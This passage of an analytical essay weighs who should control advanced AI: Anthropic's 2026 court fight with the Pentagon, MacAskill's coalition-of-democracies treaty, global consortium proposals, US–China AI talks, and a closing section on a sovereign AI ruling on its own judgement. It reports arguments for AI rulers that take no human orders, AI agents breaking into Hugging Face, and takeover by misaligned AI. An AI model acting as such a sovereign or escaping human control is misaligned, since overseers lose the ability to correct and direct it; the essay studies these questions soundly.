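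### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what can happen when an AI company and the state disagree. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. As Thubron recounts in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label more often given to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Military contractors then had to certify that they weren't using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

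The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one.

According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerned what the company did, not why. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military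 version of Claude after deployment, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, claiming that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant one, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three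 major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

So far, neither side has got what it originally wanted. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but it has not made Anthropic supply a model without the restrictions, which is much harder than excluding the company. Anthropic has kept its restrictions but lost the Pentagon as a customer, although the ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

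Excluding a company works as long as the state can buy something similar elsewhere. If Anthropic had the only AGI, a ban would mainly hurt the Pentagon, and the government would have to give in or take the company over. The majority's reasoning is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. If training a model gives a contractor enough influence over it to be a security risk, a joint venture on the Boeing pattern would leave private companies with influence over the state's most powerful weapon. A government that accepted that reasoning would want to train the AI itself.

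In a national project, no company could refuse to let the government use the AI for domestic surveillance. It is reasonable to think that elected officials, rather than a contractor, should decide how the military uses its tools. But Anthropic's restrictions also limited what the government could do to its own citizens, and Congress and the courts would have to set those limits instead. The appeals court deferred to the Pentagon in this case, which is some evidence that judges may be slow to intervene when the government invokes national security.

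### If the state were China

Part of the case for a national project would also apply to China. Its government could also protect an AI from foreign spies, and it can direct hardware and industry towards a single project more easily than Washington can. But Aschenbrenner's argument about elected control would not apply. Harris and Harris argue that a superintelligence under the Chinese Communist Party would in practice belong to Xi Jinping. With an automated economy, he would no longer need the taxes or cooperation of the Chinese people, and he might not even need the party's leading officials.

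This is a strong reason to prefer an American project to a Chinese one if those are the only choices, but a weaker reason to start one now. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and an American project could change that. The Harrises disagree, citing a Chinese plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, but a country can build many data centres without trying to build superintelligence. Beijing would also see an American project as a foreign government's attempt to gain permanent military superiority, and American elections would give people in China no say in how the United States used that power.

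## A coalition of democracies

An American project would give people in other countries no say over the AI, and Americans might be unable to restrain the officials who ran it. To address both problems, MacAskill proposes that several democracies govern the project together, with the United States as the largest member. In his note for Forethought, he compares this coalition with a purely American project, regulated private companies and a project led by the UN. He tentatively concludes that the coalition is the most desirable of the feasible options.

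### Why governments might check one another

A government that runs an AI project alone has little reason to limit its own power, since checks slow the work down and most leaders trust themselves. Governments that share a project worry that the others will use AGI to leave them powerless. MacAskill therefore expects them to demand checks as a condition of joining, including some that no government would impose on itself if it were acting alone. Japan, for example, would want protection against a future American president even if its own prime minister had no interest in limiting power as such.

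His second argument is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, independently of the others. Relying on one leader then carries a 10% risk, but the chance that five or more of the nine want this is only about 0.09%. The real figure would be higher if authoritarian movements spread from one country to another.

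This argument works best if the nine leaders have equal votes. In MacAskill's own design, the United States has more than half of the votes, so the American president is in effect the median voter on ordinary questions. The argument from mutual fear is stronger because it depends on what the smaller countries can get into the treaty before they sign. Forethought expects the other members to oppose any government that becomes more authoritarian once the project is running, but they can do so only if the treaty gives them the means.

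Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, is open to the general idea. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a September 2026 interview, he said he would give up the technology "to the right combination of governments". He worried that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could. But he was unsure about "handing over" anything, and spoke instead of oversight or "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, which he thought would take years to set up. His remark doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, and the company was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, which gave him a particular reason to distrust control by a single government.

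### How the project would work

MacAskill calls his plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium. The plan has nine founding members. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes, an alliance that already shares intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to producing advanced chips.

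Taiwan is also essential, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could invest later under the name Chinese Taipei, which it uses in the World Trade Organization. Leaving it out at the start weakens one of the main attractions of a coalition, because the nine founders could not control the whole chip supply chain without Taiwan's factories.

Members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project. The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A member could exceed it only with the project's approval, and would have to let inspectors check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

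One or more companies would build the AI under contract. The governments would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project decisively ahead of any competitor. This would be very expensive, since MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without such a project. The larger runs would also bring AGI sooner. He accepts this because a project with a large lead could pause at dangerous moments, and because he expects AI researchers to do most of the safety work once they exist, which makes time after that point more valuable than time before it. This reasoning only holds if the project does slow down later, because otherwise it would just have sped up AI development.

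The founders would also limit what the contractor could put in the model specification. For instance, the specification could not make the AI loyal to any single country or person.

Two technical safeguards would protect the other founders if the United States tried to take over the project after creating AGI. One is a set of shut-off keys for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The other is to encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing for this in a footnote to *An international project to develop AGI*, Forethought's newsletter version of the same note. The method hides a key in a mathematical curve and gives each founder one point on it. Reconstructing the curve takes any six points, and a group with only five would learn nothing about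 the key.

With one point each, any four founders could keep the weights locked by refusing to help. But the weights have to be unlocked before the model can run. If it ran in an American data centre, American officials might be able to copy the weights from the machines, unless the hardware hid them even from its operators. MacAskill proposes the division only "if technically feasible".

Finally, the treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. Forethought argues that designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AGI's help.

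### Who could outvote whom

Votes depend on equity, which MacAskill divides as follows:

- The United States has 52%.
- The other eight founders have 15% between them.
- 10% is reserved for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither attacked members nor trained very large models without permission. Half of it goes out in equal shares per country and half according to population.
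- The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to non-founding members, which can include companies and individuals.

Only countries can vote, and MacAskill does not make clear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The simplest assumption is that it does and that countries buy all of the 23%, which would give every share a vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can pass them alone, and no decision can pass without it. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States needs another 14⅔ percentage points from other members. These decisions include choosing the contractor, constraining the model specification, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. The founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need, so they could pass a major decision even if every non-founder objected.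 If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each would have almost 1.9%, so any one of them could block the decision by joining the objectors.

According to the summary of MacAskill's proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. That means six of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of its allies. His draft treaty, however, requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, if a few friendly governments had bought 15% of the equity, the United States could combine with them to overrule all eight other founders, and even to amend the treaty.

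The result also changes if some shares carry no votes. Companies might buy the whole 23%, for example, or the reserved 10% might bring money but no say. If the two-thirds requirement then applied only to shares that can vote, the United States would meet it alone:

| Who can vote | Voting shares, as % of all equity | US share of the votes | Does the US have two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every shareholder | 100 | 52.0% | No |
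| Everyone except companies, which own the 23% | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the nine founders | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |

The same problem would arise on the first day, before any of the 23% had been sold. MacAskill writes that the United States gets 52% of the votes, which suggests that the two-thirds threshold applies to all equity, whether or not it can vote. If only the founders had votes, they would then need 66⅔ of their 67 points, so the United States would need nearly all of its allies. If the wording were changed slightly to count only voting equity, the United States could meet the threshold alone, with 52 of the 67 points. The treaty itself should require that six founders agree, which would protect the allies on either reading.

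Forethought favors fixed voting shares over more familiar voting rules. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. One vote per person would let a country gain power by increasing its population, which might become very easy if digital minds counted as citizens. Fixed shares avoid both problems, although they could become badly out of proportion to countries' populations as those populations changed.

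### Whether an American majority defeats the purpose

If the United States can decide most things alone, the coalition may be little more than an American project with foreign investors. MacAskill replies that the United States would not join on terms much worse for itself, and that without the coalition it would dominate AI alone. He believes most of the benefit comes from giving allies a say in a few crucial decisions.

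That depends on whether the list of major decisions includes the crucial ones. The list covers deployment, but MacAskill does not define the word, so using a new model inside the project to do AI research might not count, even though this could start an intelligence explosion. The list does not include the decision to begin a larger training run. Members could regulate both steps through a policy for developing AI safely, which would need a two-thirds majority. If they failed to agree on one, the United States could take either step with an ordinary majority.

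Enforcing the treaty is on the list, but with 52% of the votes, the United States could block any attempt to punish it for breaking the rules. The voting rules alone could not stop an American president determined to take control, so the allies would have to rely on the technical safeguards or on threats from outside the project, such as refusing to supply chipmaking equipment. The arrangement is still better for them than a purely American project, in which they would have no votes.

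### Whether the dominant member would give up power

MacAskill's temporary treaty relies on the strongest member accepting less power later. Intelsat, an international satellite network, offers some evidence that this can happen. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build a satellite network alone in the early 1960s. The telephone company AT&T was already planning one, but it would probably have served mainly rich countries. The American government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in the developing world, so in 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements for the system.

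The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' shares guaranteed it at least 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision it needed a further 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members were still deadlocked after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay such a decision but not block it forever. Members made most decisions unanimously.

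MacAskill's plan is close to Intelsat's voting arrangement. In Intelsat, the United States needed about 31% of the votes held by others (12.5 out of 39.9). Under MacAskill's plan, it would need about the same proportion for a major decision about AGI (14⅔ out of 48) if every share had a vote.

The interim agreements also committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. Talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the country used the system, and ended COMSAT's management of the satellites after a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States, the dominant member, therefore gave up its majority, largely as it had expected to.

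The United States had good reasons to make concessions over satellites that might not apply to AGI. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans accepted weak terms at first because they thought they could bargain for better ones later, while the United States cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite. With AGI, the American lead might grow every year. If the United States were further ahead after five years than at the start, it would have less reason to make concessions, and its allies would have less leverage. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such concessions if its dominance is increasing.

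Losing a majority in Intelsat also mattered much less than losing control of superintelligence would. Satellites brought money and influence, but they could not have let one country disarm all the others. The United States could also bypass Intelsat. In 1984 Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it, and it became a private company in 2001. An AGI project that depended on being the only one would fail if its largest member set up a competitor.

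If an intelligence explosion took only a year, the temporary rules would govern all of it, and negotiations over the permanent rules might not begin until the United States already had a decisive strategic advantage. The draft treaty sets a deadline for those negotiations but doesn't specify what happens if they fail. It would be safer if the American share fell automatically on a fixed date unless the other members agreed to an extension. The United States could still break the agreement, but it could not keep its majority just by refusing to agree to new terms.

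### Why the United States might join

MacAskill thinks membership could appeal to the United States even though it is ahead in AI. Other countries would share the costs, provide researchers and guarantee a supply of chips. Some American researchers who would refuse to work for their own government might also work for a coalition.

The allies could make threats too. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories currently need. Allies could withhold such equipment, keep American AI products out of their markets, or start their own project modeled on Airbus, the joint venture through which European countries challenged Boeing. MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a bloc before approaching Washington. European governments did this in the Intelsat negotiations, but they had to give up on threatening to build a rival system because their technology was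 too far behind.

The allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites, but that leverage may not last. If the United States owned enough chips to build AGI, or could make them all at home, a threat to cut off supplies would matter much less. Allies that want a share of control therefore need to negotiate while the United States still depends on their supplies.

MacAskill admits that many of these threats seem far-fetched today. He expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe that an intelligence explosion is close, because they will then see that they could lose all their power. He thinks this belief would make a coalition more likely, but that American leaders are more likely to see AI as just another technology, like electricity, than to hold it. The belief could also make a coalition less likely, because American leaders who thought superintelligence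 would settle who controlled the world might accept almost any sacrifice to avoid sharing it.

### Countries outside the coalition

A coalition that includes America's main allies has fewer potential enemies than the United States would have alone, but it may look more threatening to those that remain. China would face a single project with more money and chips than any one country and a stated aim of getting decisively ahead. China might respond by stealing the project's model weights, racing with fewer safety precautions or attacking data centres.

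MacAskill tries to make cooperation more attractive than the alternatives. Countries in good standing would receive some of the profits, limited access to the AI and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The coalition would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose these benefits and all AI-related trade. China could join as a non-founding member and buy shares. A project open to all states would offer China more, but it would be harder to persuade the United States to accept it.

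China would have little power inside the coalition. Even if it bought the entire 23%, the founders could still pass a major decision without it, as long as they all agreed and had the required 67%. China would also need permission to train a model above the limit. Approving such requests is not listed as a major decision, and under ordinary voting rules the United States could refuse by itself. China might well conclude that it was being asked to stop competing in return for a share of the profits.

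Its larger worry would be whether the coalition would keep its promises after gaining a decisive lead. Forethought wants the reassurances to be credible, and lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with such a lead. The coalition could make some benefits harder to take back by delivering them early, for example by transferring chips or money before AGI exists. But giving a rival chips would also reduce the lead the project was meant to create. Until someone solves this problem, the promised benefits might persuade a small country that could never have competed, but they are unlikely to satisfy a nuclear power.

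### Bureaucracy and security

Nine governments could easily be slower and less competent than one. MacAskill warns that a cumbersome project might fall behind its competitors or make mistakes that let a misaligned AI take over. More people in more countries would also have access to secrets. The Five Eyes countries are used to sharing intelligence, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are outside that alliance. Each extra country with data centres also gives spies another target.

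His main answer to the worry about bureaucracy, set out in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to let the United States make day-to-day decisions and consult its allies only on the few that matter most. Intelsat provides some support for this. It launched its first satellite in 1965, within a year of the interim agreements, and covered the whole world by 1969, when an American company managed it and the Europeans had relatively little power. The negotiations to reduce American control took more than two years, and the new terms took almost two more to come into force.

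The plan avoids bureaucracy the same way it preserves American dominance, by limiting which decisions need the allies' approval. Each decision added to the major list gives the allies more protection but could also delay the project. Some delays would be useful, since having to persuade five allies before deploying a dangerous model would give the project more time to find the model's faults. But the allies might take just as long to approve an urgent security measure. The best list would therefore be short and focus on irreversible steps, such as releasing model weights or using a new system to design its successor.

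### MacAskill's growing doubts

MacAskill has become less sure that a coalition project is a good idea since he first wrote the proposal, and Forethought does not currently plan to continue most of this research. He gives two reasons in a footnote to the newsletter version.

The first is that he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven only by better software would be relatively muted. The first project to build AGI would then be less likely to leave everyone else behind, so governments would have less need to share control of it in advance. Merging the leading projects might even create a concentration of power that would not otherwise exist.

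The second is that he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve alignment. Companies want AI systems that do what customers ask, so they may work out how to make them reliable without the extra time a government monopoly would give them. This would remove one of the main benefits of a single project, but a reliable AI would still do whatever the people controlling it wanted, including helping them take power.

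Both reasons favour well-regulated private development, the alternative that already made MacAskill hesitate most, but they do little to favour a purely American project over a coalition. If the intelligence explosion is muted, the case for centralising AI under any government weakens. If the explosion is not muted and one project pulls far ahead, his original reason for wanting several governments in charge of that project still applies.

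## A global consortium of states

A coalition of democracies would give China, the country most able to build a rival AI, little power over the project. A global consortium would include China and every other willing state on more equal terms. In some proposals the consortium would build advanced AI itself, while in others it would only inspect and license what companies and governments build.

### Building AI or inspecting it

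People often call the first idea a "CERN for AGI", after the European physics laboratory that many states fund and run. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a strict version, in which the consortium would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Cloud providers would refuse training runs above the consortium's limit, governments would check one another's enforcement, and members would deny advanced chips to states that stayed out.

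The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved, because smaller training runs could then produce equally capable models. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, the limit would have to drop to about 10^21 FLOP within ten years, and inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a limit on computing power may eventually stop working.

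The consortium's researchers would work in one guarded facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. They would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would build more capable models only if they succeeded. Their first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as ones for medical research, and all members would share the results.

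OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) contains the best-known proposal for an inspectorate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI version would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of unsafe systems. Companies could begin by following these rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. OpenAI also suggested that major governments could set up a joint project, but gave no details.

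An inspectorate would have only part of the controlling role, because it could stop a company from training a model, but whoever owned the best licensed model would still decide how to use it. MAGIC would both build the most capable AI and stop rivals, so it is a candidate for the full role. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules for it and no procedure for dismissing its director. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper, promises democratic oversight. It says "world leaders and AI experts" would decide when innovation is safe, although many world leaders do not answer to voters.

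### The case for including everyone

The main argument for a global consortium is that it would include every great power. A state has much less reason to race, steal the model weights or attack the data centres if it helps run the only project and receives a share of the results. The consortium could also pause for as long as its safety tests required, whereas a national project can pause only until its rivals catch up.

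A global consortium would also represent everyone affected through their governments. A misaligned superintelligence would endanger Nigerians as much as Californians, but Nigerians would have little or no say over an American company, an American government project or a coalition of rich democracies. Hausenloy and colleagues add that poorer states cannot restrain large technology companies alone. In return for joining the ban, these states would gain some influence and a share of the benefits. As more states joined, there would also be fewer places to train a forbidden model.

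Bostrom prefers a company with shareholders around the world, but he concedes that a "CERN for AGI" run jointly by governments could be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to the great powers. He also thinks China might close its own AI projects in favour of such a body, though it would not do so for an American company.

These benefits depend on the great powers trusting the consortium, since a state gains little from a seat if it expects to lose every important vote. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they discussed international control of nuclear technology in 1946.

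### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson, an American diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. The committee thought inspection alone would fail, because countries running their own uranium plants would be rivals in a dangerous activity, and inspectors could not reliably tell peaceful intentions from military ones. The plan therefore called for an international authority to own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, including uranium mines, the plants that produced bomb material and the larger reactors. Countries could carry out safer activities, such as medical research, under licence.

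The committee wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know and would still have their own. MacAskill's plan to spread data centres among his coalition's founders follows similar reasoning.

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June. He added penalties for countries that broke the rules and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Most UN members sided with Washington at the time, so the Soviet Union expected a hostile majority to decide whether it had cheated and how to punish it. The Americans saw little value in a treaty that let a violator veto its own punishment.

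The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or international control should come first. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit inspectors and hand over its uranium industry while the United States still had the bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. The United States would then have lost its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

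In July, while the talks continued, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The plan might have failed even with better drafting, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in 1945 and the United States would not give up its monopoly first.

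An AI consortium would face both disputes again. The United States would want to keep its best models until inspectors were working in China, and China would not want to admit them while American companies kept their lead. If both countries could veto penalties, neither would have much to fear from breaking the ban, but without vetoes, other states could penalize them against their will. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and negotiate a treaty afterwards. That would require the leading country to stop first, which is close to what Washington refused to do in 1946.

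Agreement might be easier this time because neither side has a monopoly, so each could take matching steps. Both governments also risk losing control of a superintelligence, whereas a bomb could not act against its owner. But AI is harder to hand over than plutonium, because a country that gives up its model weights could secretly keep a copy.

### Secrecy, delay and rival projects

Bostrom asks how a civilian project with staff from nearly 200 countries, some perhaps under diplomatic protection, could prevent theft of its AI. CERN does not face this problem because espionage matters little in fundamental physics. Hausenloy and colleagues would invite every country to join the ban but let only a few carefully vetted researchers do the most advanced work. These researchers would work in separate groups and could go to prison for leaking secrets. The paper cites the Manhattan Project as evidence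 that large projects can keep secrets, but it is a poor example because some of the project's about 130,000 workers were Soviet spies.

The harder problem is that member states would need their own experts inside the project to trust it. If Chinese scientists could not see the most advanced work, Beijing could not rule out that the model had been secretly trained to favour the United States. If they could see it, they might take what they learned home and help China break the ban. The project could let a few experts from each great power test the model without copying its weights. This would protect the weights better than the research ideas, which people can remember.

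Bostrom also expects a global project to take too long to set up. It would need a great deal of public money and a new organisation, and he thinks even an inspectorate might take years or decades. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, but even that pace could be too slow if AGI is close. National bans on large training runs would give countries more time to negotiate, but those imposing the bans would have to stop before they knew what they would get in return.

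Even a well-funded consortium might not displace its rivals. Bostrom doubts that any consortium possible today would have enough chips and researchers to gain a commanding lead, and it might work more slowly than a company. The Soviet Union and its allies responded to Intelsat by setting up their own satellite network. Without a binding ban on other frontier projects, the consortium would compete with them rather than control advanced AI.

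MAGIC includes such a ban. Bostrom replies that if states ever became willing to accept one, they might also be willing to leave advanced AI to a single company with shareholders around the world. He grants that they might not, which weakens his reply considerably. A government that closed its own project would want a share of control that the host country could not easily take away, and shares in an American company offer little protection against the US government. His doubt about whether states will accept a ban at all is much harder to answer.

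### Sharing control with authoritarian governments

MacAskill prefers democracies as joint governors partly because he thinks they are more likely to allow extensive moral reflection, compromise and trade. A global consortium would also weaken his argument that the median leader is unlikely to want to be a dictator. If each leader in a council of nine independently had a 40% chance of wanting to be a dictator, instead of the 10% used earlier for democracies, the chance that five or more want to be one would rise from about 0.09% to about 27%.

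A mixed consortium could still be quite good at stopping one country from taking over. Even if all five leaders wanted to rule the world, they would not agree on which of them should. Xi Jinping, for example, has no reason to help an American president become a global autocrat. A powerful member that fears the others may also be a better check than a dependent ally.

A consortium would be worse at protecting people from their own governments. Members might agree that the AI must never help anyone overthrow a member government, or even that it should help each government keep order. Many rulers would like such a rule, and it could make existing dictatorships permanent. Dissidents would also have fewer places to look for help if every powerful state belonged to the same consortium.

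Supporters could reply that the consortium should have a narrow mandate. OpenAI wanted its proposed inspectorate to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. This would keep authoritarian members from imposing censorship on democracies, but it would leave them free to impose it at home. Excluding them would not free their citizens either, and it could encourage their governments to build an AI that no outsider could restrain. The decision to include them depends largely on whether a race between great powers is more dangerous than giving authoritarian governments a permanent share of control. Including them is the smaller risk if a race would probably end in war or a takeover by misaligned AI.

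### The US–China talks in 2026

Talks between the United States and China are the closest thing to a first step toward a global consortium, but neither government has proposed a joint project. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold another round by the end of November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

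The channel would let either country warn the other about a serious incident. A likely reason for a warning is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, according to the analyst Paul Triolo in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

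US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent also expects the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help a future inspectorate, which would need tests that both countries accepted.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not take major military actions on its own (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so it is hard to know what either side thinks it promised. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US–China AI dialogue.

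Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would seem to rule out a consortium with power over American companies. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

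A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it does not let either country inspect or limit the other's AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 but did not agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1987.

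## An AI system that rules in its own right

An AI that rules in its own right would take orders from no one, whereas people would direct an AI controlled by a company, government or consortium. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI company who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. He would prefer something else, but thinks this would be much better than everyone dying. Teslo found such views common in San Francisco.

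### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes AI systems by how much they do without being asked. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out an order and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own judgement. If a dangerous new virus appeared, an oracle could explain how to stop it when asked, and a genie could stop it when ordered to. A sovereign with the goal of protecting human health would notice the outbreak and act without being told to.

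People can ignore the answers of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, which makes it seem the safest type, but anyone with sole access to a superintelligent one could ask it how to build a weapon or carry out a coup. A genie, which carries out commands, would be even more useful to a would-be dictator. A sovereign, which acts on its own judgment, could refuse to help such a person, but it could also refuse to help anyone else.

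Bostrom thought the difference between a genie and a sovereign was smaller than it looks. A genie that followed orders literally could do terrible harm, so its builders would want it to act on what people meant. If it understood their intentions well enough to do that safely, it would need few orders.

An obedient AI could also end up making the important decisions because nobody could check its work. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they argue that even an AI designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people no longer understand its decisions. A president who approves every plan the AI proposes without being able to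 judge them is in control only in name.

### The case for an AI ruler

Human rulers reward the factions that keep them in power, and may stay in office because they fear prison if they leave. A well-made AI would have no family to enrich and no supporters to pay off. It would have no use for a bribe unless the money helped it pursue its goals, and its builders could choose goals that gave it no reason to favour one group over another.

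An AI ruler might also be able to keep promises that no human ruler can. A coalition's promises to China, for example, would be only as reliable as its members' future leaders. An AI could have the promise among its goals and never hand power to a successor. The United States and China could agree on how to divide the benefits of AI, build a system to enforce the agreement, and inspect its goals together before switching it on. This is the most attractive feature of a sovereign AI, but it depends on knowing what an AI's goals are, which researchers cannot yet reliably determine.

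Some supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical, according to Mills (2026) in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. They compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

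The comparison works for tasks where people agree on what counts as success. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, the passenger still chooses the destination, and a regulator can take a faulty car off the road. People disagree about how to divide wealth or when to go to war, so no statistic could show that an AI makes those decisions better unless someone first said what it should aim for.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

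Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of superintelligence, gave the best-known answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He argued that an AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. In his view, programmers should not simply give the AI their own morality, because that morality might contain errors as serious as those of earlier centuries.

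His simplest example involves two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly thinks it is in box A will choose box A, but in another sense this person wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting the person's volition. The AI would find humanity's volition roughly as follows:

1. It models the minds of all living people.
2. It extrapolates each person's wishes. That is, it predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further together with everyone else.
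3. It judges how far it can rely on each prediction. It gives less weight to a wish if the prediction is very uncertain, if the person's wishes contradict one another, or if the wish is so far from the person's present views that they would not recognise it.
4. It looks for coherence, meaning wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose. Blocking an action takes less agreement than approving one.
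5. It acts on the coherent wishes and leaves other matters alone. If people's extrapolated wishes favour a different arrangement, the AI can replace itself.

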